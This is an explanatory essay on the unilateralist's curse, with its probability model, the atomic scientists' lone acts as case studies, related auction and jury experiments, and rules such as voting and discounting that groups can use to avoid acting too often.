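# The unilateralist's curse and the atomic scientists who acted alone

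## The argument, the bomb and the five physicists

The unilateralist's curse is an argument about groups in which any member can take the same step alone, and each decides by asking whether the step would do good. Their guesses will differ. Since one person is enough, the step happens as soon as the most optimistic member is convinced, however many of the others think it a mistake. Such a group will carry out too many bad ideas even if nobody in it is selfish or reckless, and the problem gets worse as more people have the power to act.

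Three Oxford researchers set out the argument, first in a working paper for the university's Future of Humanity Institute, Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas (2013), *The Unilateralist's Curse*, and then in the journal *Social Epistemology*, as Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*. In their most everyday example, a sports team is planning a surprise party for its coach's birthday. One player decides that it would be more fun to tell the coach in advance, and does so. This spoils the surprise, even though all the other players thought it was the better plan. A team of twenty is more likely than a team of five to include a player who talks, even though the merits of the surprise are the same.

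The same structure appears in cases with higher stakes. Bostrom and colleagues imagine twenty nations, each able to cool the planet by releasing sulfate aerosols. Nineteen decide against it and one goes ahead. In a reply to the paper, Armstrong (2016) accepts the argument outright, saying it "has the advantage of being true". He supposes that most cities could afford such a project too, in which case somebody would almost certainly start it.

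In a *unilateralist situation*, each of several agents can bring about or block a step that affects all of them, whatever the others want. The *unilateralist's curse* is the tendency for such steps to happen too often when each agent acts on a personal estimate of their value. In the reverse, the *spoiler case*, one agent's refusal defeats something that needs everyone's cooperation, as when a single permanent member of the UN Security Council vetoes a resolution. Bostrom and colleagues propose a remedy, the *principle of conformity*, under which agents in a unilateralist situation should lower their readiness to act alone until the expected excess of action is gone.

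One of their historical examples comes from atomic physics. In 1939 the Polish physicist Joseph Rotblat realised that splitting uranium might produce an explosion of unprecedented power, and decided to tell nobody. Others had probably realised the same thing and kept quiet too. When war broke out, he changed his mind and confided in colleagues. The paper credits this with triggering the British bomb project, but that is open to doubt. Ord (2022), in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*, credits the start of the project to a 1940 memorandum by two other physicists, Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls. It is often hard to tell whose act made the difference, even when the act is famous and the archives are open.

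Still, the bomb is a good case for testing the argument. Individual scientists faced choices they knew at the time were important, and historians have since worked out what most of them knew. Ord, who wrote his study for the Centre for the Governance of AI, treats the bomb as a reference case for later technologies, including AI, but warns that there is no reason to expect events to happen the same way again.

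### From fission to the hydrogen bomb

In December 1938 the German chemist Otto Hahn discovered fission, in which a neutron splits a uranium nucleus and releases part of its energy. A weapon also needs a chain reaction, in which each split frees enough neutrons to cause more than one further split. By late April 1939 a French team had published measurements showing that uranium frees enough neutrons for this. A week later, officials in Berlin held a secret meeting on fission, and a secret project in the German war office followed.

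The American programme began with a letter signed by Albert Einstein, which Physics World's *Leo Szilard* dates to 2 August 1939. According to the Nuclear Museum, the economist Alexander Sachs delivered it to President Roosevelt that October. By Ord's account, a badly run and poorly funded committee handled the work for about the first three years, and its head filed away a British report on the bomb without showing it to his own scientists. The Manhattan Project followed, with its weapons laboratory at Los Alamos in New Mexico. The United States spent more than a hundred times as much in the programme's last three years as in its first three.

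American aircraft dropped one bomb on Hiroshima on 6 August 1945 and another on Nagasaki three days later. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949. In January 1950 President Truman ordered work to go ahead on the hydrogen bomb, a far more powerful weapon that uses a fission explosion to set off nuclear fusion. The United States tested a fusion device in 1952. The Soviet Union followed in 1953 with a device that drew most of its power from fission.

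### Five people and what they did

**Leo Szilard** was a Hungarian physicist who fled Germany for London in 1933 and thought of the neutron chain reaction there, five years before anybody knew about fission. In early 1939 he was in New York with "neither a job nor a home", in the words of the historian of physics Spencer Weart, but nobody else had spent years on the problem. The relevant act is his campaign to keep chain-reaction research out of print. His recollections in *The Intellectual Migration* describe a letter of 2 February 1939 asking Frédéric Joliot-Curie, who led the French team, not to publish, but Joliot-Curie published anyway.

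**Niels Bohr**, the Danish Nobel laureate, escaped from occupied Denmark in the autumn of 1943 and became a consultant at Los Alamos. He knew what the project could do, and he was famous enough to meet heads of government. In 1944, hoping to prevent an arms race, he urged Roosevelt and Churchill to tell the Soviet Union about the bomb before using it. Finn Aaserud records in *Niels Bohr’s mission for an ‘open world’* that the British minister responsible for the project and the British ambassador in Washington advised Bohr privately but thought it was the wrong time to back him officially.

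**Klaus Fuchs** was a German physicist who joined the British programme in May 1941 and worked at Los Alamos from August 1944 to August 1946. He gave Soviet intelligence detailed documents on the implosion bomb, the design used at Nagasaki, in which explosives crush a plutonium core. According to *The Mysterious Affair at Peierls (Part 1)*, a post on an espionage history blog, he was identified in 1949 from decrypted Soviet messages. He confessed, and a British court convicted him in early 1950.

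**Theodore Hall**, an American physicist, did much the same thing as Fuchs at the same laboratory, Los Alamos. He was much younger than the rest, turning nineteen in October 1944. According to Ord's chronology, that same month he described the implosion bomb and ways to purify plutonium to the Soviets.

**Edward Teller**, another Hungarian émigré, had helped Szilard with the secrecy campaign and the approach to Roosevelt in 1939. In the summer of 1942 he and Robert Oppenheimer, the future director of Los Alamos, led a group that studied whether a fission explosion could ignite fusion. The act considered here is his campaign after the Soviet test of August 1949, when he pressed officials and members of Congress for an all-out effort to build the hydrogen bomb.

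| Act | Could he do it alone? | How many others could have done it? | Was it authorised? | Could it be undone? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Szilard asks physicists to withhold results, 1939–40 | No. Every team with results had to agree | Any physicist could ask, and any team with results could refuse | Nobody had asked him to, and no rule forbade it | Yes. A withheld paper can appear later |
| Bohr urges Roosevelt and Churchill to inform the Soviet Union, 1944 | No. The two leaders had to decide | Very few scientists could reach both men | In part: private advice from senior officials, no official backing | The request, yes. The disclosure he wanted, no |
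| Fuchs gives bomb secrets to the Soviet Union, 1940s | Yes, with a courier | An unknown share of several thousand people, some of whom did | No. It was a crime | No |
| Hall gives bomb secrets to the Soviet Union, from October 1944 | Yes, with a courier | As for Fuchs | No | No |
| Teller presses for the hydrogen bomb, 1949–50 | No. Truman had to decide | Several cleared scientists could, and some did | Yes. He argued with people entitled to hear him | The order, yes. The knowledge gained from a successful test, no |

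These five cases differ in kind. Fuchs and Hall correspond to the player who tells the coach. Szilard is the teammate who asks everybody to keep quiet, and Joliot-Curie is the player who talks. Bohr and Teller went to the captain. Bohr had two captains to persuade, which made his task harder. A principle that people should hold back from acting alone applies directly to Fuchs, Hall and Joliot-Curie. It applies much less to somebody who makes a case and leaves the decision to others, as Bohr did. In his 1944 memorandum to Roosevelt, which he reprinted in Bohr (1950), *Open Letter to the United Nations*, he concedes that only "the responsible statesmen" can judge what is politically possible.

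Asking cannot always be separated cleanly from acting, though, because a person who only wants to ask may have to disclose something to be heard. Bohr reached Roosevelt through Felix Frankfurter, a Supreme Court justice who had no formal clearance to hear about the bomb. By Aaserud's account, Bohr talked only after Frankfurter indicated that he already knew of the project. The President was still unhappy. *Bush's Memo of Conference* (Bush, 1944), a note by the government's chief science administrator, records that Roosevelt wanted to know how far Bohr was trusted and how Frankfurter had come to know anything about the project.

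The number of others is the hardest column to fill in. Ord cites an estimate of 6,000 to 10,000 scientists for the whole Manhattan Project, perhaps a third to a half of them at Los Alamos. Most of them cannot have known the implosion design in as much detail as Fuchs did, so the figure is far too high as a count of people who could have leaked that design. But it may be too low as a count of people who could have leaked something useful, because it leaves out the machinists, one of whom, David Greenglass, passed on details of the bomb's explosive lenses. Ord's list of spies includes at least four people besides Fuchs and Hall who gave the Soviets atomic secrets. The leaks therefore satisfy the premise that several people could each have acted alone, since several did.

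The last column matters because the curse is worst when nobody can reverse the step. Bostrom and colleagues think the curse persists in a milder form even for reversible steps, since people waste effort undoing them and the damage may come before anybody notices. Szilard's request would have done the least harm of the five if it had been a mistake, because the physicists could still have published a few months late.

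The argument also requires that agents act for the common good and disagree about what serves it, so it doesn't cover a spy who sells secrets for cash. Fuchs and Hall probably meet this condition. Ord reports that Soviet recruiters rarely offered physicists money and found appeals to the "good of the world" more effective. He also points out that the Soviet Union was an ally at the time and was openly receiving vast quantities of American goods and industrial information.

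### Judging a decision before and after

Knowing how these stories ended makes them harder to judge. We can judge an act *ex ante*, by what the person knew or could have found out at the time, or *ex post*, by what followed. The two judgments often differ. Suppose the coach turns out to hate surprises. The player who talked has then spared everyone an awkward evening, but he didn't know that when he spoke, and his teammates would be unwise to trust his discretion next year.

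In 1942 Teller noticed that the heat of a nuclear explosion might start a self-sustaining fusion reaction in the surrounding air or water and set fire to the whole planet. After further calculations, the physicists, including Teller, concluded that this could not happen. Wartime secrecy ruled out external review. The first test went ahead in 1945, and the atmosphere did not ignite.

Ord is not sure that the decision to go ahead was sound, because of a test nine years later. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo bomb expected a yield of 5 megatons. They had assumed that lithium-7, one of the two lithium isotopes in its fuel, would contribute nothing. It contributed more than the other isotope did, and the bomb exploded with three times the predicted force. The Los Alamos scientists had spent much longer on that calculation than on the one about the atmosphere, and they knew more about fusion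 by then. Ord argues that when the downside is the end of the world, the chance of a major error in the calculation ought to be below 1 per cent. One later error is weak evidence for an error rate, but it does bear on how much anyone should have trusted the 1942 result. That result turned out to be right, but the physicists may still not have checked it well enough to justify risking everything on it.

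A decision can also be reasonable even if the person who made it later regrets the outcome. After the war Einstein regretted the letter to Roosevelt and said that if he had known the Germans would fail to build a bomb, "I would have done nothing." He did not know that at the time, and Ord thinks that racing Germany was reasonable on the evidence then available. Ord adds that the threat was serious even in hindsight, because the Germans made a political commitment earlier than the Americans did and spent more on the V-2 rocket than the United States spent on the Manhattan Project.

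Hindsight also makes Bohr look better than he should. Ord observes that Bohr's plan had relatively little downside because Soviet spies had already obtained the secrets it would have put at risk. This is true, but neither Bohr nor Churchill knew it when Churchill dismissed the plan, so it is no criticism of Churchill.

The principle of conformity is an *ex ante* principle, based on the level of restraint that would be *expected* to remove the excess of action. A lone act that turned out well therefore does not refute it, just as a winning lottery ticket does not refute the advice against buying one. A whole history of such acts would be a more serious objection, which Bostrom and colleagues raise themselves. They call it "backtesting" the principle. Much of what people now regard as progress came from mavericks whose contemporaries disapproved. Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers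 on the Vietnam War, would presumably have lost a vote among the officials with access to them. A contributor to *The Unilateralist's Curse Is Mostly Good*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, makes a similar case and cites Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who in 1983 judged a warning of American missiles to be a false alarm.

They reply that lone acts may be easier to remember when they succeed. They add that the curse could be real and still have done good on balance, if other pressures, such as deference to authority, were holding people back too much. The first point seems stronger, because Ellsberg and Petrov are famous for how things turned out. Nobody has a fair sample of lone acts, which would be good evidence about whether people should act alone.

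The five physicists' famous cases can show whether people really faced the situation the argument describes and what a given rule would have required of them at the time. Five such cases cannot settle whether acting alone does more good than harm on average. Hall faced his decision in October 1944, when Germany was still fighting, the Soviet Union was an ally, and no atomic bomb had yet exploded.

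## How the most optimistic actor comes to decide for everyone

Bostrom and colleagues show in a short derivation that a larger group is more likely to take a bad step. This follows from how independent errors combine and requires no assumption about anyone's character.

### From one person's error to the group's

Suppose that N agents can each carry out the same act. The act's true value, V*, is positive if the act would do good on balance and negative if it would do harm. Nobody knows V*, so each agent estimates it with a random error d and acts if the estimate, V* + d, is above zero. F(x) is the probability that an agent's error is at most x.

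1. An agent acts when V* + d is above zero, which means when d is larger than −V*. The probability of that is 1 − F(−V*), so the agent holds back with probability F(−V*).
2. If the errors are independent, the probability that all N agents hold back is F(−V*) multiplied by itself N times, or F(−V*)^N.
3. The act happens unless everybody holds back. The probability that someone acts is therefore 1 − F(−V*)^N.

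When the act is harmful, F(−V*) is the chance that one agent correctly refrains. Any chance below 1, however high, comes close to zero when multiplied by itself enough times.

In their examples, Bostrom and colleagues draw each agent's error from the standard normal distribution, a bell curve with an average of zero and a standard deviation of one, so a typical error has a size of 1. If an act has V* = −1, its harm is as large as a typical error. An agent will wrongly favour it only if his error is above +1, which happens 15.9 per cent of the time, and he refrains the other 84.1 per cent. Two agents both refrain with probability 0.841 × 0.841, or 71 per cent, so the chance that at least one of them acts is 29 per cent.

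| Agents able to act | Chance that someone acts if errors are independent | If half the error variance is common to all | If everyone makes the same error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 16% | 16% |
| 2 | 29% | 25% | 16% |
| 4 | 50% | 37% | 16% |
| 5 | 58% | 41% | 16% |
| 10 | 82% | 54% | 16% |
| 20 | 97% | 65% | 16% |

According to the paper, the chance passes 50 per cent with four agents. It is actually 49.9 per cent with four and 57.8 per cent with five, but this doesn't affect the rest of the argument.

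The unilateralist's curse is less likely to lead to very bad acts than to mildly bad ones. If five agents judge an act with independent errors, and its value is measured in units of a typical error, at least one of them will carry out an act worth −0.5 about 84 per cent of the time, an act worth −2 about 11 per cent of the time and an act worth −3 less than 1 per cent of the time. But when people guess how a leaked weapon design will affect the next fifty years of world politics, their errors may be as large as the harm itself, so even a catastrophe may be worth only −1 on this scale.

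The same arithmetic makes a group less likely than a single agent to miss a good idea. One agent would miss an act worth +1 about 16 per cent of the time, while five agents would all miss it about once in 10,000 times. Whether five independent actors do worse than one therefore depends on how many of the ideas are bad. If half the ideas are worth +1 and half are worth −1, a single agent gets 16 per cent of them wrong and the five get 29 per cent wrong, nearly always by acting on a bad idea. But if fewer than about 27 per cent of the ideas are bad, the five make fewer mistakes than the one. So although the curse makes bad acts too frequent, a world with fewer people able to act would not necessarily be better.

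### The auction and the jury

Nobody in the model is selfish or biased towards action. The errors average out to zero, so the mean of the estimates would be right on average. But the group's behaviour depends on the highest estimate. With standard normal errors, the highest estimate is too high by an average of 1.16 among five people and 1.87 among twenty.

Economists knew this effect from auctions before anyone applied it to altruists. *I Won the Auction but Don't Want the Prize* (Bazerman and Samuelson, 1983) gives the example of an oil company bidding against a dozen others for an offshore lease when none of them has good information about how much oil is there. The lease is worth about the same to whichever company gets it. The company with the highest estimate tends to bid the most, and its estimate tends to be the highest because it has overestimated the most. This is the *winner's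 curse*, the tendency of auction winners to have overestimated the value of what they bought. More bidders make it worse, just as more agents make the unilateralist's curse worse.

Bostrom and colleagues say that the winner's curse and the unilateralist's curse have the same structure but involve different aims, since a bidder wants a profit for himself and the agents in their model want to do good. An oil company that overbids loses its own money, but when someone wrongly decides to release dangerous research, the people who correctly decided against releasing it suffer too.

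The same five people would do much better if they voted. The Marquis de Condorcet's jury theorem, published in 1785, concerns a group choosing between two answers, one of them right. If each member is more likely than not to be right, and their errors are independent, a majority vote becomes more reliable as the group grows. With V* = −1, each of the five has a 16 per cent chance of wrongly favouring the act. The chance that the act goes ahead is 58 per cent if any one of them can act alone, but only 3 per cent if a majority must agree. Bostrom and colleagues call the curse the obverse of Condorcet's theorem, which they state in terms of the group's average estimate rather than votes. In either version, a large group has good information collectively, but it can still act on its worst judgement if any member can act alone.

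### When one refusal is enough

In Norse mythology, the goddess Hel agrees to release the dead god Baldr from the underworld if everything in the world, living and dead, weeps for him. Only one giantess refuses, so Baldr stays in the underworld. Bostrom and colleagues use the story to introduce the spoiler case. More ordinary examples are a play that cannot be rehearsed without its full cast and a treaty that takes effect only when every signatory has ratified it.

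The same mathematics applies with the sign reversed when anyone can block an act. The act goes ahead only if all N estimates are above zero, so the most pessimistic person decides. Suppose a treaty is worth +1 and each country has an 84 per cent chance of seeing that it is good. Five countries all see it 42 per cent of the time, and in the other 58 per cent at least one of them blocks a good treaty. The group does too little in such cases, so an agent who takes the curse seriously should be slower to refuse. The paper's principle of conformity therefore covers both directions and isn't a general recommendation of caution.

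Some situations fit both descriptions. Joliot-Curie's decision to publish could count as spoiling the joint policy of secrecy that Szilard wanted or as taking a step alone. Either description would have given him reason to be warier of his own judgment, since the arguments for secrecy were also arguments against publication. Bohr's case differs because either Roosevelt or Churchill could stop the approach to the Soviet Union that he wanted. If the two men were equally well informed and their errors were independent, the model would predict too few such approaches.

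### Five premises

The formula applies only where its assumptions are true, or near enough. There are five of them, and historical evidence can bear on each.

1. Several agents are able to act alone.
2. Each acts on a personal estimate of the act's value.
3. All of them aim at the common good.
4. Their errors are at least partly independent.
5. The value of the act does not depend on who does it.

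*Digital minds advocacy and the unilateralist's curse*, a blog post on campaigning for the interests of possible AI minds, sets conditions close to the first and third, and also requires them to be only approximately true. That seems right, because most of these premises can be only partly true, which weakens the result but doesn't eliminate it.

**The first premise is that several agents can each act alone.** If only one person can act, the chance of a mistake in the example stays at 16 per cent, which is ordinary human error. If there are five people but at least two must act together, the chance is 18 per cent, so requiring a second willing person removes nearly all of the risk added by having five people.

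The number of people able to act can also grow without anyone noticing. Bostrom and colleagues write that until the late 1970s, perhaps only four governments knew how the hydrogen bomb worked, and all four had chosen to keep it secret. Then staff at the American magazine *The Progressive* worked it out themselves and published it, arguing that secrecy left nuclear policy in the hands of a security elite. Someone who had counted only the four governments would have thought the secret much safer than it was.

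Premise 2 is that each person acts on their own estimate of the action's value. It fails if people consult each other, obey a rule, or adjust for being one of several who could act. They can make that adjustment without ever communicating.

Suppose an act is as likely to be good as bad, and each of five people has a private piece of evidence that points the right way three times out of four. One of them finds that her evidence favours the act. By itself, that makes the act 75 per cent likely to be good. But her choice settles the outcome only if the other four hold back. If they are following their own evidence, four pieces of evidence then point against the act and only hers points in favour. On all five pieces together, the chance that the act is good is 1 in 28, or less than 4 per cent. She should therefore hold back, even though her own evidence is favourable and she has not spoken to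 anybody.

The calculation assumes that the others are naive. If all five reason as she does, she can no longer infer the others' evidence from their silence, and working out what each should do becomes much harder. The curse arises only when people take their own estimates at face value. Fully rational agents would not do this, although they could still make mistakes.

The third premise is that all the actors aim at the common good. If some of them want something else, the act may happen even more often, but for a different reason. Someone who expects to profit from the act may go ahead even if he estimates the harm accurately, so giving the group better information won't stop him.

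One of the paper's examples doesn't fit the premise that each actor is trying to serve the common good. Bostrom and colleagues cite Thomas Austin, a wealthy grazier who in 1859 imported a dozen or two rabbits into Australia, where their descendants destroyed large areas of farmland. Many other people could have done the same, and he clearly underestimated the damage. But he reportedly wanted the rabbits for "a touch of home" and some hunting, so he seems to have been pleasing himself more than acting on a mistaken view of what Australia needed.

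People who mean well may also disagree about what is good. Two physicists could have agreed about every likely effect of ending the American monopoly on the bomb and still have disagreed about whether to end it. The person who acts is then the one whose values most favour the act, and he may have made no factual error. The chance that somebody acts still rises with the number of people who could. But the model no longer has a single true value for the act, so it can't be used to show that acting was a mistake.

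**Premise 4 is that errors are at least partly independent.** If everybody makes exactly the same error, they all act or they all refrain, so a group of twenty is no more likely to act than one person, and the last column of the table stays at 16 per cent. The column beside it covers an intermediate case, in which half the variance of each person's error comes from something they share, such as a misleading briefing. The chance that at least one of ten people acts is then 54 per cent, compared with 82 per cent if their errors are independent, so the curse is milder but still substantial.

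Shared error offers no real protection, though, because it also removes the benefit of voting. If everyone makes the same error, the majority will also be wrong 16 per cent of the time. Scientists who trained in the same few departments, worked on the same project and got their news of Germany from the same sources may therefore suffer less from the unilateralist's curse and more from collective error.

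**Premise 5: the value does not depend on who acts.** This premise fails in a race. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models rivals competing to deploy artificial general intelligence (AI with abilities as broad as a human's), where either rival's system could cause a disaster that harms both. The worse a competitor expects the disaster to be, the more willing it is to go first, if it believes its own safeguards are better than its rival's.

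The paper presents this result as a formal statement of the unilateralist's curse, but it is a different problem. In Bostrom and colleagues' model, everybody is estimating the same quantity, so pooling the estimates would help. In the race, each side is estimating the value of going first itself, which is a different quantity for each side. Discussion might persuade one side that its safeguards are worse than it thought, but even with perfect information it would still be better for the safer side to win. The scientists who wanted an American bomb because they feared a German one were reasoning about a race of this kind.

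### What people do when one person can decide

Lewis, Allen and colleagues (2024) tested the curse in *It Only Takes One*, which reports eight experiments with 1,518 participants and three supplementary studies with another 847. Elected policymakers, doctors, AI researchers, lawyers and judges made hypothetical decisions in some of the experiments, and members of the public played economic games in others. Everyone who could force an event had the same goal but different information about whether the event would serve it. People usually forced events too often. Many acted when their own information made the event look only slightly better than the alternative, even though others might have known more.

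In one of the games, a prize is equally likely to be in box A or box B. The group opens A unless at least one member insists on B. Each member privately receives a hint that points to one of the boxes and has a strength from 51 to 100, the percentage chance that the hint is correct. Before seeing the hint, each member decides how strong a hint towards B would have to be for him to insist on B.

Baldava fitted curves to the experimental data in *Unilateralist*, a 2025 computer simulation of this game. For a penny prize and a group of three, the fitted average threshold is about 76, close to the best choice of 75. In a group of fifty, the best threshold is about 97, because so many other people might receive a misleading hint, but the fitted average rises only to 77. If all fifty used that average, at least one of them would wrongly insist on B in about 94 per cent of the rounds in which the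 prize was in A, compared with about 6 per cent at the best threshold. The curves fit the data only roughly, so the exact percentages are unreliable, but the broad pattern is that people were about cautious enough for a small group and hardly adjusted for a large one.

Auction experiments had found the same failure to adjust four decades earlier. Bazerman and Samuelson had 419 business students in twelve classes bid for lots such as 800 pennies or 200 large paper clips, with a stated value for each clip. Every lot was worth $8.00, but the students did not know this. The auctions had 4 to 26 bidders, and the researchers told the students how many people they were bidding against.

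The students were generally cautious. Their average estimate of a lot's value was $5.13, well below the true value, and they typically bid less than half their own estimate. The winning bid still averaged $10.01 over 48 auctions, an average loss of $2.01 for the winner. Bids did not change measurably with the number of competitors, even though a bidder facing 25 rivals has much more reason to distrust a high estimate than one facing three. The economist Thaler (1988) points out in *Anomalies* that a winner's curse cannot occur if all the bidders are rational.

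Bidding in experiments that Charles Holt and Roger Sherman published in 1994 fits much better with people overlooking what another person's choice reveals about that person's information than with simple eagerness to win. Eagerness would have pushed bids up in all three designs, but in one of them naive reasoning leads people to bid too little. *Cursed Rationalizability* (2026) compares the results with several theories. In the design that produces a winner's curse, the average bid was 3.78, where fully rational bidders would have offered about 3.00. In the reverse design, the average was 0.74, compared with a rational bid of about 1.00. In the third design, where naive and rational bidders should both offer about 2.00, the average was 2.03.

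People sometimes do consider what it implies about others' evidence if their own choice is decisive. A jury that must be unanimous to convict is a spoiler case, since one vote to acquit prevents a conviction. A juror's vote then matters only if all the others vote to convict, which suggests that their evidence points to guilt. So a juror whose own evidence points weakly to innocence may do better to vote for conviction. Guarnaschelli, McKelvey and Palfrey (2000), in *An Experimental Study of Jury Decision Rules*, tested this with groups of three and six, comparing majority rule with unanimity and varying whether members could talk before voting. Under unanimity, a large fraction voted for the equivalent of conviction against their own evidence, roughly as game theory predicts. *Experimental Study of Strategic Voting*, which used larger juries, describes the effect as real but generally weaker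 than the theory implies.

It may matter that jurors know they are part of a joint decision, while a person who can act alone has less to remind him of the others. In experiments on unilateral decisions, participants disliked being solely responsible for an outcome that turned out unexpectedly badly, so they sometimes declined to force an event that looked desirable. Lewis and colleagues found that this reluctance was usually too weak to prevent excessive action, but that it reduced the excess when only a few people could act and they knew the stakes were high. A physicist at Los Alamos knew the stakes. He would have been less sure how many of his colleagues could do what he was considering, and those with the same idea had good reason not to mention it.

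## Rules for deciding when others could also act

The players planning the coach's surprise could agree that only the captain may tell him. They could also vote, or each could resolve to keep quiet unless the case for telling him looks overwhelming. Any of these rules would protect the surprise better than letting each player decide alone. Bostrom and colleagues discuss several such rules and present them as ways of following one general principle.

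### The principle of conformity

The principle for anyone acting for the common good in a unilateralist situation is to "reduce your likelihood of unilaterally undertaking or spoiling the initiative" to the level that, judged *ex ante*, would "lift the curse". Bostrom and colleagues define a policy as lifting the curse if, when everyone follows it, it would remove any excess or shortage of action that the curse would otherwise produce.

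This aim is modest, because a group can lift the curse and still make many mistakes, as long as it doesn't lean towards action merely because many people are able to act. The definition also applies only if everyone follows the policy, which is often the hardest part in practice. It doesn't include a method, so the principle is of little use without more specific rules.

Some of the rules change what a person believes about the act, while others restrict only what he does. The paper's slogan for the second kind is "comply in action, defy in thought". A player who loses the vote can go on thinking that the coach ought to know, and can keep telling his teammates so. Accepting the result may look irrational, since he is passing up something he believes would do good. In their working paper, Bostrom and colleagues compare this to the legal philosopher Joseph Raz's account of authority, which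 holds that a person should accept an authority if he would follow his own reasons better by obeying it than by judging each case himself. The most optimistic of twenty people may well be in that position.

### Six rules

The *deliberation rule* is that, before acting, people should share their evidence and reasons with the others who could act. Ideally, they all then have the same information and act on their best joint estimate, where individual errors partly cancel out. The mathematician Robert Aumann proved in 1976 that rational people who start from the same beliefs, and who know each other's conclusions and each other's rationality, cannot disagree. In practice, people often still disagree, even after a thorough briefing and a long discussion.

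The *discount rule* is to act only if one's estimate of the act's value is far enough above zero to allow for the possibility of being the most optimistic of those who could act. Sensible bidders in auctions similarly bid what they would expect the lot to be worth if they learned that they had won, which is less than they expect it to be worth beforehand. When one person can block an act, he should do so only if his estimate is well below zero, because he may be the most pessimistic.

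If N agents each act only when their estimate is above T, an act of value V goes ahead with probability 1 − F(T − V)^N, where F is the cumulative distribution of the errors in their estimates. The best threshold is the T that maximises the average of V × [1 − F(T − V)^N] over all the acts that might come up. In the paper's example, the values of these acts follow a bell curve centred on zero, with the same spread as the errors, and the best threshold is 0.54 for two agents and 1 for four. The same formula gives about 1.1 for five agents and 1.8 for twenty.

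The threshold is 1 because a person with that estimate should be roughly indifferent between acting and not acting, once he accounts for the others. In this example, good and bad acts are equally common and estimates are noisy, so someone with an estimate of +1 should expect a true value of only +0.5. If three other people could have acted and all their estimates were below 1, the expected value falls to about zero.

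Under the *institution rule*, people defer to existing laws, customs or authorities, provided that everyone doing so would lift the curse. These institutions need not have legal force. After two studies that some thought could help make biological weapons, a group of scientific journals agreed to screen papers for material especially easy to misuse and to seek outside advice on publishing them. Where no suitable institution exists, the people involved can create one. In 1974 a large group of American microbiologists agreed to stop research on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different sources, until they could discuss its safety. The moratorium held until a conference at Asilomar in February 1975, which produced broadly agreed guidelines for resuming the work.

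The *vote rule* is to seek a majority vote among those able to act, obey the result and encourage the others to obey it too. Such a vote in effect follows the median estimate, so one wildly optimistic person can't decide the outcome. It also reduces shared bias somewhat, if people's biases are at least partly independent.

Under the *imagined-vote rule*, each person acts only if he believes that a majority of those able to act would vote in favour. Unlike an actual vote, this requires no meeting or even a list of members.

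Finally, the group can leave the decision to an arbitrary member. In Bostrom and colleagues' version, the tallest person able to act does so if he thinks the act is good, and everybody else refrains. They don't expect people to adopt this rule, and it offers no protection if the tallest person is biased or badly informed. The rule still lifts the curse, even though height has nothing to do with judgement, because only one person decides whether to act.

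### How five people do under each rule

The following table compares the rules for five people with independent, standard normal errors. The last column gives the average value gained per idea if half the ideas are worth −1 and half are worth +1. Someone who always knew the true value would score 0.50.

| Rule | Chance of action when V* = −1 | Chance of action when V* = +1 | Average result |
|---|---|---|---|
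| None: each acts on his own estimate | 58% | nearly 100% | 0.21 |
| Arbitrary decider | 16% | 84% | 0.34 |
| Discount rule with a threshold of 1 | 11% | 97% | 0.43 |
| Vote rule | 3% | 97% | 0.47 |
| Deliberation rule, with all five estimates averaged | 1% | 99% | 0.49 |

The arbitrary decider removes the curse, since his errors are equally likely in either direction, but he ignores what the other four know. He misses 16 per cent of the good ideas, while five people acting on their own estimates would miss almost none. The discount rule is better on both counts. It lets through slightly more bad ideas than a vote and just as many good ones, without the five having to speak to each other.

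In the paper's example, a threshold of 1 is slightly too low for five people. At the best threshold, about 1.1, they would carry out 8 per cent of the bad acts and 95 per cent of the good ones.

The table has no row for the institution rule because its results depend on the institution. If the law gives the decision to one official who is as well informed as each of the five, the group does as well as it would with an arbitrary decider. If the law gives it to a committee of five that votes, the group does as well as under the vote rule.

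The imagined-vote rule is harder to rank because its value depends on how well people can predict the vote. It works as well as a real vote if all five predict perfectly, but does nothing if each has only his own evidence. Somebody with a favourable estimate will think the act is probably good, so he will also expect most of the others to have favourable estimates. He will therefore imagine winning the vote, as will anybody else with a favourable estimate, which takes the group back to 58 per cent. Bostrom and colleagues say that even inaccurate predictions would help somewhat, as long as the optimists realise that they are optimists. The benefit depends almost entirely on that condition. A person can meet it by remembering what his colleagues have said about similar cases, or by asking why none of them has already acted.

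### Would rational people need a rule?

A rational agent would ask why none of the others has acted. According to a LessWrong post, *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed*, people who discuss the curse informally tend to miss this and treat the curse as a problem for any group of altruists who act alone. The post adapts a jury model from Feddersen and Pesendorfer's *Convicting the Innocent* (1998).

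Suppose several scientists can each write a paper that is equally likely to do good or harm. Each has an independent impression of which it will do, and that impression is right with probability p. They all want the same thing, a mistake is equally bad in either direction, and they cannot talk to each other. The post shows that if each scientist plans to write the paper when his own impression is favourable, their plans are not an *equilibrium*, meaning a set of strategies in which nobody could do better by changing only his own.

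Under this plan, a scientist's choice matters only if all n − 1 of the others had unfavourable impressions. His favourable impression cancels one of theirs, so the chance that the paper is good is 1 / (1 + (p / (1 − p))^(n − 2)).

When there are at least three scientists and their impressions are better than chance, this probability is always below one half. It is 1 in 28 for five scientists with 75 per cent accuracy, as worked out earlier, and about 1 in 1.6 million for fifteen with the same accuracy. Each scientist would therefore do better to stay silent whatever he thinks, which gives him a reason to abandon the plan.

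Permanent silence doesn't work either. If the others would stay silent whatever they thought, a scientist learns nothing from their silence, and he should write if his favourable impression is 75 per cent reliable. So each scientist would write if he expected the others always to stay silent, but not if he expected them to follow their impressions.

The way out is for each scientist to leave it partly to chance. He stays silent if his impression is unfavourable, and if it is favourable he writes with some probability g. The right g makes him indifferent between writing and staying silent when he is decisive, which happens when

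p(1 − gp)^(n − 1) = (1 − p)(1 − g(1 − p))^(n − 1).

The left side is the chance that a good paper gives him a favourable impression and nobody else writes it. The right side is the same chance for a bad paper. For fifteen scientists with 75 per cent accuracy, g is about 15 per cent. Game theorists call acting with a set probability a *mixed strategy*. Bostrom and colleagues had already made a similar point in a footnote, noting that agents who see a green light that is right 75 per cent of the time do better to act only some of the time, and less often as their number grows.

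Rationality improves matters, but not as much as one might hope, as the results for fifteen scientists show.

| What the fifteen do | A bad paper comes out | A good paper stays unwritten |
|---|---|---|
| Each follows his own impression | 99% | almost never |
| Each writes on a favourable impression 15% of the time | 43% | 18% |
| One named person decides | 25% | 25% |
| They take a majority vote | 2% | 2% |

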